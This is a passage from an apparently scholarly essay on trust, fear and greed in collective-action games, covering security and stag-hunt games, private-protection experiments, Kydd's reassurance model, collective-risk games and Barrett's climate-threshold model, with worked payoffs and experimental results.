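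The reversal concerns earnings rather than safety. As long as *V* is below *c*, maximin players always choose the higher effort, so they are better protected. That protection may be worth the waste if it also benefits people who have no say, such as future generations, because the players' earnings don't include those benefits.

Adding players also makes universal distrust more wasteful. Suppose 20 countries face the same choice with *V* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, and one working measure protects them all. If each assumes the worst, each still chooses 0.5, protection is practically certain, and each earns 0.375. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each chooses only about 0.09, protection is 84% likely, and each earns about 0.42. All of this assumes that the measures fail independently. If one mutation would hide a virus from every laboratory, the extra laboratories that countries build out of distrust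 add little, because they are mostly duplicates.

Maximin does badly in a stag hunt, where it always selects the hare. Two hunters who follow it get 3 each when they could have had 4. In both the stag hunt and the security game, the worst the other player can do is not contribute. This makes a player's own measure more valuable in the security game, because nothing else would prevent the disaster, but it makes the player's effort useless in the stag hunt. Hargreaves Heap and Seven also find that maximin players do better than Nash players in a model of spending on arms.

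### Do people respond this way?

*Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity* (le Roux and Kelsey, 2015) reports an experiment on how players behave when they are unsure about their partners. The 181 participants, students in India and Britain, played a weakest-effort game and then a best-effort game. In each, they chose an effort between 100 and 150 and lost half a point for every unit.

In the best-effort game, a player who chooses an effort of 150 earns 75 whatever the other player chooses. A player who chooses 100 earns 100 if the other chooses 150, but only 50 if both choose 100. In the weakest-effort game, the low effort is the safe choice because it always earns 50. Choosing 150 earns 75 if the other player does the same, but 25 if the other chooses 100.

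If only these two efforts were available, players who wanted the highest average earnings would need to know only the probability that the other player would choose 150. If it is below one half, they should choose 150 in the best-effort game and 100 in the weakest-effort game. If it is above one half, they should do the opposite. Doubt that the other player will choose 150 should therefore raise effort in the best-effort game and lower it in the weakest-effort game.

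Some students played each game against two different partners, which gave 241 pairs of choices. In 84 pairs, the student chose a low effort (100 to 120) in the weakest-effort game and a high one in the best-effort game, as we would expect if students doubted that their partners would choose a high effort. The opposite pattern occurred in 42 pairs. Generosity doesn't explain this difference well, because a generous player has reason to choose a high effort in both games.

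The remaining 115 pairs showed no switch between low and high, so the effect is far from universal. Le Roux and Kelsey also inferred the players' doubts from their choices instead of asking what they expected. That inference may be unreliable, because Exeter students were no more cautious with Indian partners than with fellow Exeter students, although le Roux and Kelsey had expected unfamiliar partners to make them more cautious.

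### Protection that covers only its owner

A government can also spend money on measures that protect only its own population, such as building shelters, storing food and medicine, or adapting its coast to a higher sea level. These measures work without anyone else's cooperation, so a government that expects joint efforts to fail has more reason to pay for them. A laboratory that detects viruses would also benefit the country's neighbours, but these measures don't.

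*Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons* (Gross and De Dreu, 2019) reports an experiment on this choice. The paper compares the choice to that of villagers facing a flood, who can build one dam around the whole village or each build one around their own house.

The 160 participants played in groups of four. Each received 100 points over ten rounds and could put them in a shared pool, put them in a private pool, or keep them. If the shared pool reached 160 points, everyone in the group kept their remaining points, including players who had contributed nothing. A private pool that reached its target protected only its owner's remaining points. Players who had neither kind of protection at the end lost everything. A fair share of the shared target was 40 points, and the private target varied between 40 and 80.

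When private protection cost twice a fair share, 80% of players solved the problem together, but 99% solved it alone when the private option cost the same as a fair share. On average, groups switched to the shared solution only once private protection cost more than 1.7 times a fair share. Many players were therefore willing to pay a large premium to avoid depending on the others.

Paying that premium can be rational. A player who spends 68 points on private protection is sure to keep 32, while one who contributes a fair share of 40 keeps 60 if the group succeeds and nothing if it fails. Relying on the group earns more on average only if its chance of success is above 32/60, or about 53%. This calculation simplifies the game, because real players could watch the shared pool grow and change their plans. Still, a player needs only moderate doubt about the group to switch to private protection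 at 1.7 times the fair share.

Gross and De Dreu acknowledge that they cannot tell whether players chose private protection because they feared exploitation, because the group might miss its target, or simply because they preferred to rely on themselves. Selfishness explains this choice less well. Players who paid less than their share when private protection was expensive were about as likely as anyone else to choose it when it became cheaper, and a separate test of generosity did not predict how much people invested in it.

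In a second experiment, players could pay to fine one another. Groups then chose the shared solution more often, but free riding did not fall. The most generous contributors mainly fined players who were investing in private protection. Some of those players fined them back, and groups ended up with less overall.

These experiments suggest that if national stockpiles become cheaper relative to a joint one, support for the joint one should fall, even among governments that were willing to pay their share. They do not show that a government with its own stockpile distrusts others.

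### What happens when trust changes

Lo Iacono, Sonmez and Fairbrother come closer to isolating trust in *The effect of trusting contexts in social dilemmas* (2024) because they changed it deliberately. Their 371 participants, in 70 groups, first played 15 rounds of a trust game. One player decided whether to hand money to a partner, the experimenters multiplied any money handed over, and the partner decided whether to return a share. The payoffs strongly rewarded trusting and honest behaviour in some groups and discouraged it in others. Players in the high-trust groups handed over the money 72% of the time, compared with 40% in the low-trust groups. Their partners returned a share 65% of the time, compared with 46%.

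The same groups then played a version of the dam game, in which each player received 10 units in each of ten rounds. The shared target was 240 units, or 40 each in a full group of six, while private protection cost 60. Both kinds of group began similarly, but from the third round the low-trust groups moved money from the shared pool to private protection.

Over the whole game, players in high-trust groups put 1.22 more units per round into the shared pool and 1.24 fewer into private protection. Their groups were 34 percentage points more likely to reach the shared target, and each group wasted about 57 fewer units. Lo Iacono and colleagues found virtually no difference in free riding, though they had expected more of it in the high-trust groups, where there would be more to exploit.

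The free-riding result is less precise than it looks. The measure counts every unit that a player kept before reaching a solution, so someone who contributed a fair share of 4 units a round would still be recorded as free riding by 6 units. The margin of error also allows a true difference of about 0.6 units a round in either direction. A large effect is unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a modest one.

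People who have just dealt with honest partners in the trust game may also feel more obliged to do their part, whatever they expect the others to do. The experiment therefore shows that a history of trusting exchange shifts money towards shared protection, but it does not show how much of the shift comes from confidence in the others.

A government that builds its own vaccine factory after its neighbours have let it down would be a comparable case among states. The experiment makes it plausible that this history affects the choice, and not just the price of the factory. It gives less reason to hope that good relations in one setting will spread to others. Participants in the high-trust groups came to trust the other participants more, but their trust in people generally and their support for environmental policies did not clearly increase. Successful dealings between a few governments might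 therefore do little for a treaty with 190 others.

### When only some can protect themselves

Countries differ greatly in what they can afford alone. Gross, Veistola and colleagues (2020), in *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality*, studied that difference with 50 groups of four players. In half of the groups, every player received 90 points a round. In the other half, two players received 120 and two received 60. The shared target was 180 points, or 45 each if split equally. Private protection cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points.

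Without a private option, groups reached the shared target 78% of the time, with little difference between equal and unequal groups. Cooperation declined as private protection became cheaper. When it cost 45, none of the equal groups reached the target, and 93% of their members protected themselves instead. This wasted little, because private protection then cost no more than an equal share of the target.

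The unequal groups had a more serious problem because their poorer players could not afford private protection when it cost 65 or 75 points. The two poorer players also couldn't reach the shared target without help, since they had only 120 points between them. Richer players often put nothing into the shared pool. Poorer players put in a larger share of their points and still ran the highest risk of losing everything. The gap in earnings widened as private protection became cheaper.

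Gross and colleagues argue that self-reliance helps to separate fear from greed. A free rider hopes to profit from other people's contributions, but a player who has paid for private protection gains nothing from them. By this reasoning, buying private protection may reflect fear but cannot reflect greed.

Their own results complicate the argument, because self-reliance seems to have more to do with self-interest when some people can afford it and others can't. When richer players withdrew from the shared pool, poorer players responded by contributing more, and Gross and colleagues suggest that the richer players used the private option partly to coerce them. Richer players who cared less about other people's welfare in a separate task also contributed less to the shared pool. In the 2019 experiment, where everyone had the same options, generosity had not predicted private investment.

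Before the last round of each block was final, players could also vote to let an outsider decide for the group. The outsiders favoured shared solutions and would have narrowed the gap in earnings. About 51% of the poorer players voted to hand over the decision, compared with 37% of the richer ones. Only 30% of the group votes produced a majority in favour.

Of these experiments, the ones with unequal groups most resemble a world in which some countries have vaccine manufacturers and others have none. A rich country may decline to fund a shared vaccine supply because it doesn't need one. Reassuring it that other countries will contribute would not change that, and the poorer countries may be unable to make up the difference however much they trust each other.

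### How far shelters and stockpiles resemble the experiments

In all of these dam games, private protection works perfectly, but few national measures against a global catastrophe would. A sea wall does not save harvests from drought, and a food reserve eventually runs out.

Cooperation is more attractive when private protection is incomplete. Suppose private protection costs 60 of a player's 100 points, as in the trust experiment. If it works perfectly, the player keeps 40, and relying on the group is better only if the group's chance of success is above 40/60, or 67%. If it saves only half of what is left, the player keeps 20, and relying on the group is better at any chance above 33%. The experiments may therefore overstate how readily governments would abandon joint efforts, if those governments are realistic about how well their shelters would work. A government that overrates its shelters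 would behave more like the players.

The games also leave out side effects. A player who chose the private option took money away from the shared pool but did not otherwise affect the other players. Vaccinating a country's own population also slows the spread of a disease to its neighbours, so a government that acts out of distrust can help the countries it distrusts. Buying up masks or grain during a shortage leaves less for everyone else.

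## Contributions that pay only if others contribute

A national food reserve is useful whatever other countries do, but a country's contribution to a joint target may be wasted if others fall short. The payoffs determine how confident a selfish government must be that others will contribute before it does so itself.

### Required confidence

Let *q* be the probability that the other player cooperates. In a two-player game, cooperating earns *q*R + (1 − *q*)S on average and defecting earns *q*T + (1 − *q*)P. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

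*q*(R − T) ≥ (1 − *q*)(P − S)

The left side is the advantage of joining a cooperator, and the right side is fear, each multiplied by its probability. Solving for *q* gives the required confidence, the lowest probability of cooperation at which a selfish player should cooperate:

*q* ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

In the stag hunt, fear is 3 and R − T is 1, so the required confidence is 3/(1 + 3), or 75%. A 50% chance that the other hunter would cooperate was therefore not enough for the selfish hunter.

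The formula applies only where R exceeds T, so it does not cover the prisoner's dilemma. The penalty that turned the earlier prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt cut T from 4 to 2.5. This left fear at 1 and made R − T equal to 0.5, so the required confidence is 67%. Cutting T further, to 1, lowers the required confidence to 33%. Stronger incentives are therefore still useful after greed has been eliminated, because they reduce the trust that players need.

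### When states doubt each other's motives

In 1651 Thomas Hobbes distinguished people who attack for gain from people who attack for safety because they mistrust their neighbours. The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a formal theory of the second motive in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. He defines trust as a belief that the other side "prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting one's own cooperation" (quoted in Wheeler 2008), which makes it confidence in motives rather than in behaviour.

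*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version of Kydd's model. Each of two states is either normal or bad, and knows only its own type. A bad state is always aggressive. A normal state gets 1 if both are peaceful and 0 if both are aggressive. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, if it attacks a peaceful rival, and loses *l* if it is peaceful and the rival attacks. Two normal states are therefore in a stag hunt, but neither can be sure the other is normal.

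Suppose normal states intend to keep the peace. Fear is then *l*, and the advantage of answering peace with peace is 1 − *g*. A normal state should be peaceful if its probability that the other is bad is no higher than

(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*)

The largest chance of a bad rival that a state can tolerate is one minus the required confidence. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, that is one in three. If new weapons make surprise attacks more effective, so that *g* = 0.8 and *l* = 2, it falls to 9%. Peace can therefore break down even if neither state's opinion of the other has changed.

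Both states' doubts about each other have to be below the limit. Suppose everyone knows that one state is normal, but that state has serious doubts about its rival. The first state will arm out of fear, and the rival, expecting this, will arm too, even if it is normal and has no doubts about the first state's motives.

Peace isn't guaranteed even when each state thinks the other is probably normal. If each normal state expects the other to arm, arming is the best response, so mutual aggression is always an equilibrium. Suppose a state is 90% sure that its rival is normal but thinks a normal rival has only an even chance of staying peaceful. It then puts the chance of peaceful behaviour at 45%, well below the 67% required in the first example.

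Wheeler, drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, objects to Kydd's account because a pure egoist can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit someone, whereas trust requires people who are prepared to give up some advantage. That is a fair objection to calling Kydd's concept trust in the everyday sense. But a normal state in this model prefers peace, so it gives up nothing by keeping the peace with a peaceful neighbour. Its neighbours need only what Yamagishi calls assurance, though they may not have it.

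States can sometimes learn about each other's motives by taking a limited risk. In Kydd's reassurance game, they play twice. The first example can be extended to two equally important rounds, assuming that a bad state never pretends to be peaceful. A normal state that starts peacefully loses 1 if its rival is bad, but it learns what kind of rival it faces. If both are normal, they can cooperate safely in the second round. A peaceful start is now worthwhile up to a 60% chance that the rival is bad, rather than 33%.

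The assumption that bad states never pretend matters a great deal, because a bad state could make a friendly gesture that requires little sacrifice and attack later. To be reassuring, a gesture has to require more sacrifice than a bad state would accept. Kydd interprets Mikhail Gorbachev's steps to disengage the Soviet Union from Europe in the late 1980s, many of them unilateral, as such gestures.

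It also helps if the states move in turn, as it does in an ordinary stag hunt, provided the second state can see what the first did. With *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, a state that moves first and expects a normal rival to copy it can tolerate up to a 50% chance that the rival is bad. Below that limit, there is no longer an equilibrium in which both are certain to be aggressive. But if the rival would mistake one peaceful move in four for an attack, the limit falls back to 33%.

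Kydd thinks mistrust between two normal states probably causes a small proportion of the conflicts we observe, especially as information improves. If so, most conflicts involve at least one state that really would exploit the other, and reassurance would not have prevented them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this conclusion depends on the game being played only once. Suppose two normal states interact repeatedly. One stands down its forces, and the other mistakes this for preparation to attack and mobilises. If the first state knew about the mistake, it could discount the mobilisation and try again. Otherwise, it has to treat the mobilisation as evidence that its rival is bad, and it may mobilise too. Tragic conflict can then be fairly likely even when mistakes are very rare.

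They see something similar in the dispute over Taiwan. In 2022 China's defence minister said China would "fight to the very end" if Taiwan seceded. American officials took this as an escalation, while the Chinese side maintained it only restated existing policy. The example shows that such misunderstandings occur, but not that they explain most of the tension. China and the United States also want different things for Taiwan, and they still would if they understood each other's statements perfectly.

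### A joint target with a known risk

Global risks usually involve more than two actors. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised the collective-risk game to model the prevention of dangerous climate change. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it holds less, each player loses all their remaining money with probability *p*. Players don't get their contributions back in either case.

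Everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium for every *p* below 1. If the other five players give nothing, the sixth cannot reach the target even by giving all €40, so any contribution is wasted. A player who keeps the €40 has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) × €40, which is €4 at *p* = 0.9.

Reaching the target can also be an equilibrium, but only if the total is exactly €120, since if the total were higher, someone could give less without causing a failure. A player who gives *x* towards an exact total keeps €40 − *x*. By giving nothing instead, that player would make the group miss the target and expect (1 − *p*) × €40. Contributing is therefore worthwhile only if *x* is at most *p* × €40. Six such contributions can add up to €120 only if *p* is at least 1/2. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a study in which language models play the game, proves that no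 other equilibria in total contributions exist for *p* below 1.

Below *p* = 1/2, the group as a whole also does best by giving nothing. At *p* = 0.3, six players who accept the risk expect €28 each, compared with €20 if they share the cost of removing it. Missing the target at this level of risk is a failure to cooperate only if the group's members dislike risk enough to pay for certainty.

When *p* is above 1/2, the players can divide the bill in many ways. At *p* = 0.9, a player will give up to €36 if that contribution decides whether the target is met. Three players could give €36 each, a fourth €12, and the last two nothing, and none of them would gain by changing their contribution alone. The two who give nothing keep €40 each, while the three largest contributors keep €4 each. Every player wants the target met but would rather be one of those who pay less, so the game involves a dispute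 over shares as well as a problem of trust.

### How greater danger reduces the need for trust

To isolate the trust problem, suppose that everyone decides once, that a fair share is €20, and that the other five give either exactly €100 or so little that the group will fail whatever the sixth player does. A player who gives €20 keeps €20 if the others give €100, and otherwise expects (1 − *p*) × €20. A player who gives nothing expects (1 − *p*) × €40 in both cases. In the notation of the two-player game, R is €20, S is (1 − *p*) × €20, and T and P are both (1 − *p*) × €40. The required confidence is then

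(1 − *p*) / *p*

| Risk if the target is missed | Gives €20, others give €100 | Gives €20, others give too little | Gives nothing | Required confidence in the group | Required confidence in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €20 | €10 | €20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | €20 | €6 | €12 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | €20 | €2 | €4 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | €20 | €0.20 | €0.40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |

A selfish player needs to be certain that the others will do their part when *p* = 0.5, but an 11% chance is enough when *p* = 0.9. A wasted contribution costs less when the danger is greater, because the player would probably have lost the money anyway. The required chance reaches zero only when *p* reaches 1, so a selfish player who is sure that the others will fail has no reason to contribute even at a 99% risk.

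The last column assumes that each of the other five independently gives either €20 or nothing. All five must contribute, so the player needs much more confidence in each of them than in the group. The gap widens as groups grow. With 20 players and a target of €400, a player at *p* = 0.9 still needs 11% confidence in the group, but 89% confidence in each of the other 19. If contributors think about their partners one by one, greater danger helps less than the group figure suggests.

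The answer changes if the others might give more than €100. If they give €120 or more, the target is safe without the sixth player, who would do best to keep everything. The condition for giving €20 then becomes

probability of exactly €100 − probability of €120 or more ≥ (1 − *p*) / *p*

Suppose that, at *p* = 0.9, a player thinks there is a 50% chance that the others will give €100 in total, a 45% chance that they will give at least €120, and a 5% chance that they will give far too little. The first chance exceeds the second by only 5 percentage points, less than the 11 needed to make giving worthwhile. The player can expect to end up with €19.10 after giving €20 and €20.20 after giving nothing, so a player who is 95% sure that the others will do at least their share should still give nothing. More confidence in the others strengthens the case for giving only if it makes the player's own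 contribution more likely to be decisive.

Playing over ten rounds makes it easier for players to learn what the others will do. At *p* = 0.9, if the group fails, a player who gives €2 in the first round and nothing afterwards loses only €0.20 in expectation compared with giving nothing at all. As in Kydd's reassurance game, a small first contribution can provide information before larger sums are at stake. However, playing over several rounds doesn't remove the equilibrium in which nobody gives, and players who have seen generous early contributions may also try to leave the remaining contributions to others.

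### Barrett's model of a catastrophic threshold

In the collective-risk game, contributions are useless except for reaching the target. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions also reduce ordinary, gradual warming. Barrett combines the two effects in a model with *N* identical countries. If a country cuts emissions by *a* and all countries together cut them by *A*, its payoff is

*bA* − *ca*²/2 if *A* reaches the threshold *M*

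*bA* − *ca*²/2 − *X* if *A* falls short of *M*

Here *b* is each country's benefit from a unit of cuts made anywhere, *c* determines how quickly the cost of cutting rises, and *X* is the damage a catastrophe does to each country. Without the risk of a catastrophe, a selfish country cuts *b*/*c*, the point at which one more unit would cost it as much as it gains.

Suppose every other country cuts its equal share, *M*/*N*. A selfish country will do the same, rather than fall back to *b*/*c*, if

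*X* ≥ (*c*/2) × (*M*/*N* − *b*/*c*)²

The right side is the net cost of the additional cuts. Barrett's example has 20 countries, *b* = *c* = 1, and a threshold of 600, so each country's equal share is 30. A country would cut 1 if it acted only against gradual warming. If all 20 do their share, each gets 600 − 450 = 150. A country that cuts only 1 while the others do their share gets 571 − 0.5 − *X*. Doing its share is therefore better if *X* is more than 420.5.

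The countries as a group should avoid the catastrophe at a much lower level of damage. If they cooperated only against gradual warming, each would cut 20 units and get 200 − *X*. Meeting the threshold gives them 150 each, so it is worthwhile once *X* reaches 50. Under the same payoff function, if the others cut only 1 unit each, a single country would have to cut 581 to meet the threshold, which is worthwhile for it only if *X* is at least 168,200.

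| Damage to each country (*X*) | What a selfish country does about the threshold | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Ignores it, as the group should | None |
| 50 to 420.5 | Falls short even if all the others do their share | Self-interest |
| 420.5 to 168,200 | Does its share if it is confident enough in the others | Distrust |
| Above 168,200 | Would meet it alone if nobody else helped | Self-interest, as each waits for another |

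The obstacle can therefore change from self-interest to distrust and back again as the damage grows, even though the countries and the technology stay the same. The range from 50 to 420.5 exists only because the cuts also slow gradual warming. If *b* were zero, both boundaries would be 450, and countries could coordinate to avoid any catastrophe worth avoiding together. Raising *b* to 1 makes prevention much more attractive to the group but only slightly more so to a country deciding for itself, because most of the extra benefit goes to other countries.

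A country's additional cuts cost it a net 420.5 whatever the others do, and save it *X* if all the others do their share. In the range where distrust is the obstacle, if the cuts would otherwise be too small to matter, the country's confidence that the others will do their share must be at least 420.5/*X*. This is 42% at *X* = 1,000 and 10% at *X* = 4,205. As with *p* in the collective-risk game, a worse catastrophe reduces the trust that countries need.

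Barrett regards this as the easy case. Half of Milinski's student groups missed the target at *p* = 0.9, which Barrett attributes to the players being unable to communicate. Governments can negotiate, and he calculates that a treaty would lead them to the better equilibrium. But the model assumes that all countries have the same payoffs and know this. Kydd's problem returns if some countries might have different payoffs.

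Suppose *X* is 1,000 for most countries, but each has a 5% chance of being a country that would suffer damage of only 300. Such a country would contribute less than its share even if all the others contributed theirs. For any one country, the chance that none of the other 19 is of this kind is about 38%, less than the 42% required. The group can therefore fail even if every country would in fact have been willing to do its share. A promise would not solve this, because a country that planned to contribute less could make the same promise.

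### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Uncertainty about the damage doesn't change Barrett's results if countries care only about expected payoffs. If *X* has an even chance of being 0 or 2,000, its expected value is 1,000. A country that causes the group to miss a known threshold by one unit still bears that whole expected loss. The collective-risk game works the same way, with a known target and an uncertain loss. Barrett's real-world example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. People knew the deadline but not how bad the failures would be.

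An uncertain threshold has a very different effect, which is easiest to see in a simpler version of the model. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a game in which each of ten players can buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought pays all ten players €0.05 each. If the group buys too few, each player loses €15.

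If the players know that they need 150 chips, an equal share is ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which cost €6 in total. A player who expects the others to buy their share has no reason to buy less. After subtracting the chips' ordinary benefit, leaving out one expensive chip saves €0.95 and buying nothing saves €5.25, but either choice costs the player €15.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any value between 100 and 200. Each extra chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the ordinary benefit included, the chip returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group as a whole, so the players should jointly buy all 200. But a selfish player will not pay €1 for a return of €0.20, even if certain that everyone else will buy every chip they can.

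Without the expensive chips, the group can't get beyond 100, the bottom of the range, so the cheap chips do nothing to reduce the risk. Each cheap chip then costs €0.10 and returns only €0.05. The only equilibrium is to buy nothing, which makes the catastrophe certain. The players agree on the danger and would all gain by removing it, but even complete trust in one another wouldn't change the result, because uncertainty about the threshold has made self-interest the obstacle instead of distrust.

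In the example with 20 countries, Barrett reports that *X* must rise from 421 to 8,703 for countries to coordinate on eliminating the risk if the threshold lies anywhere between 590 and 610, and to 11,560 if the range is 500 to 700. If these figures are correct, even a small amount of uncertainty about the threshold would cause most of the harm to coordination.

These figures appear to be too high, especially for the narrow range. Each country must cut 30.5 units to rule out a catastrophe in that range. A country that cuts slightly less saves about 29.5 and raises the risk by 5 percentage points for each unit it holds back. An *X* of 590 is enough to deter this, and it also deters a country from cutting only 1 unit. Barrett's own formula for a country's best response implies the same number. For the range from 500 to 700, the corresponding figure is 6,800.

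A little uncertainty is therefore less harmful than Barrett's figures suggest, but a lot still makes coordination much harder. With the wider range, the group does better by eliminating the risk than by ignoring it once *X* exceeds 113, but countries deciding separately won't eliminate it until *X* is 60 times as large. If *X* is 1,000, they can coordinate on complete safety only if they know the threshold is within about 17 units of 600.

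Assuming that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range also favours coordination, because it gives countries a definite level of cuts at which the danger ends. If the probabilities tail off gradually, there is no such level. Each country then weighs the cost of cutting one more unit against a slightly lower risk, as it would for gradual warming. Barrett finds that countries might still coordinate if they are few, the damage is very large, and the threshold is almost certain to lie in a narrow range, but he does not expect climate change to meet these conditions. Evidence from the distant past puts the carbon dioxide concentration at which the polar ice sheets would disappear anywhere between 350 and 550 parts per million.

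Research could narrow such ranges. Some systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which might serve as a warning. But Barrett notes that looking for this slowdown can miss real thresholds and signal ones that don't exist. It also works only when a threshold is near, and by then the cuts needed to avoid it may be so expensive that countries will coordinate only if crossing it would cause an enormous loss.

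## Experiments that remove fear or greed

The calculations so far assume selfish actors who understand their payoffs. Experimenters can check how real people behave by changing a game's payoffs so that only greed or only fear remains.

### Refunds and forced payments

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, removed fear or greed from a game played in groups of seven. Each player had $5 and decided once whether to keep it or give it. If enough players gave (three in some groups, five in others), all seven received a $10 bonus, so givers ended with $10 and the others with $15. If too few gave, the givers lost their $5 and nobody received a bonus.

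A second version refunded givers their $5 if the group fell short. A third version in effect made everyone contribute if the group succeeded. If enough players gave, those who had kept their $5 received only $5 more, so everybody ended with $10.

The table shows how much better or worse off a player is after giving instead of keeping the money.

| | Group fails either way | Player's $5 is decisive | Group succeeds either way |
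|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | −$5 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Refund | $0 | +$5 | −$5 |
| Forced payment | −$5 | +$5 | $0 |

The loss in the first column is fear, which the refund removes. The loss in the last column is greed, which forced payment removes.

*Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of such experiments, gives the contribution rates below. The last two columns estimate how often groups would succeed if each member independently contributed at those rates.

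| | Gave, 3 needed | Gave, 5 needed | Success, 3 needed | Success, 5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | 51% | 64% | 79% | 51% |
| Refund | 61% | 65% | 91% | 53% |
| Forced payment | 86% | 93% | Over 99% | 99% |

Across three experiments, Dawes and colleagues found that the refund did not increase giving compared with the standard game, while forced payment increased it significantly. Greed therefore limited giving in these experiments more than fear did.

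Their explanation is that a refund can discourage a player from giving by encouraging the others to give. With a refund, a selfish player gains $5 by giving if the gift is decisive and loses $5 if the group would have succeeded anyway, so the player should give only if the gift is more likely to be decisive than unnecessary. Suppose the group needs three givers and each of the six others gives with a probability of 20%. The player's gift then has a 25% chance of being decisive and a 10% chance of being unnecessary, so giving is worthwhile. If the refund raises the others' probability of giving to 50%, those chances become 23% and 66%, and the player should keep the money.

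Under forced payment, by contrast, a player loses by giving only if the group fails anyway. If the others each give with a probability of 20%, the group has a 66% chance of failing even if the player gives, so a selfish player should not give. If that probability is 50%, the chance of failure drops to 11%, and the player should give. Confidence in the others therefore makes forced payment work better, which is why Dawes and colleagues call it "stable". Their players' expectations of each other gave this explanation some support, but they concluded that it also had to take motives into account.

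More than half of the players gave in the standard game, which selfish calculation can't explain. A selfish player should give only if the gift has at least a 50% chance of being decisive, and that chance never exceeds 33% if the six others decide independently and are all equally likely to give.

### Fear of other people's greed

Under forced payment, a giver can still lose as much as in the standard game but has more reason to expect the others to give, since they can no longer profit by holding back. The high rate of giving therefore doesn't prove that players in the standard game wanted to free ride, because they may only have suspected that others did. A refund doesn't give players this reason to trust the others, who are still tempted to keep their money.

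Kurzban et al. (2001) point out that "fear" also has two meanings in this research. It can mean a fear of wasting one's money or a reluctance to give when others aren't giving, which they call "being free ridden". The refund removes only the first. If three players give and the group succeeds, each ends with $10 while the other four have $15. A player who hates being exploited may refuse to give even with a guaranteed refund, and only forced payment removes that concern.

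The experiment is therefore good evidence that fear of wasting $5 was not the main obstacle. It is weaker evidence that players wanted to exploit each other, because people who were willing to pay their share but not to subsidise others would also have contributed under forced payment.

### Disagreement between experiments

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) name two other experiments that compared the same kind of game with and without a refund. In Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), *Provision of step-level public goods*, 12 groups of five played several rounds, and each group needed three givers to succeed. Both fear and greed reduced giving, but greed had the larger effect. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989) let players give any part of their money in each of several rounds, and Ledyard reports that refunds significantly increased contributions.

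These results match those of Dawes and colleagues on greed but not on fear. Repetition may explain the difference. In a single decision, players can only imagine that their gift will be wasted, whereas in a repeated game they may have just lost money in a failed round. A refund would then stop them from giving up. The experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

Later researchers have cited a 1986 experiment by Yamagishi and Sato both for the stronger effect of greed and for the idea that people hold back because they fear others will. These are compatible, because players can respond strongly to payoffs that reward greed and still base their decisions on what they expect from others. According to Balliet and Van Lange, the correlation between what players expected and what they gave was 0.84 and 0.70 in the experiment's two samples.

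Prisoner's dilemmas offer another way to separate the motives. An experimenter can increase greed by raising T, the payoff for defecting when the other player cooperates, or increase fear by lowering S, the payoff for cooperating when the other player defects. *Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) found that both greed and fear predicted whether people cooperated in four such games. Players were also more likely to cooperate if they had previously coordinated on the best outcome of another game. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that greed had a larger effect than fear.

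Other researchers have reached the opposite conclusion. *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2012) found that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did in games with unequal outcomes. According to *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005), Pruitt and Kimmel (1977) reviewed more than 1,000 studies of the prisoner's dilemma and blamed distrust rather than greed for failures to cooperate.

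Much of that early research used repeated games, in which distrust should matter more even to selfish players. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 over ten rounds, steady cooperation earns 30 against a partner who cooperates until betrayed, while steady defection earns 22. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating once and then defecting earns 19, while always defecting earns 20. Ignoring the temptation to cheat in the last round, a selfish player should start by cooperating if there is at least a one in nine chance that the partner is the first kind, so the choice depends on how much the player trusts the partner.

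The economist Friederike Mengel also blamed fear for failures in one-shot games. In a 2018 analysis of 73 games without repeated partners, she found that cooperation was lower when fear was greater but had no clear relation to greed. People are held back less by the temptation to free ride than by the fear of exploitation, Mengel (2019) argues in *What stops us cooperating?*

Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the same data, excluding games that were not true prisoner's dilemmas and games in which the players would have earned more in total if one had exploited the other than if both had cooperated. In the remaining 36 games, neither fear nor greed had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of greed was larger than that of fear, but too imprecise to support a conclusion.

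They then ran new experiments that varied fear and greed separately. They kept R at 500 points, set T at 600 or 800 and P at 200 or 400, and chose S to make fear either 55% or 90% of P. A group of 162 British students and 160 online workers played the eight resulting games without learning any results until the end. In a follow-up, each of 1,609 online workers played just one of the eight. The table gives the average cooperation rates.

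| Change in payoffs | Students, eight games | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear rises from 55% to 90% of P | 38% to 36% | 50% to 48% | 56% to 55% |
| Greed rises from 17% to 38% of T | 41% to 33% | 54% to 44% | 56% to 55% |
| Gain from mutual cooperation rises from 20% to 60% of R | 32% to 42% | 46% to 52% | 52% to 59% |

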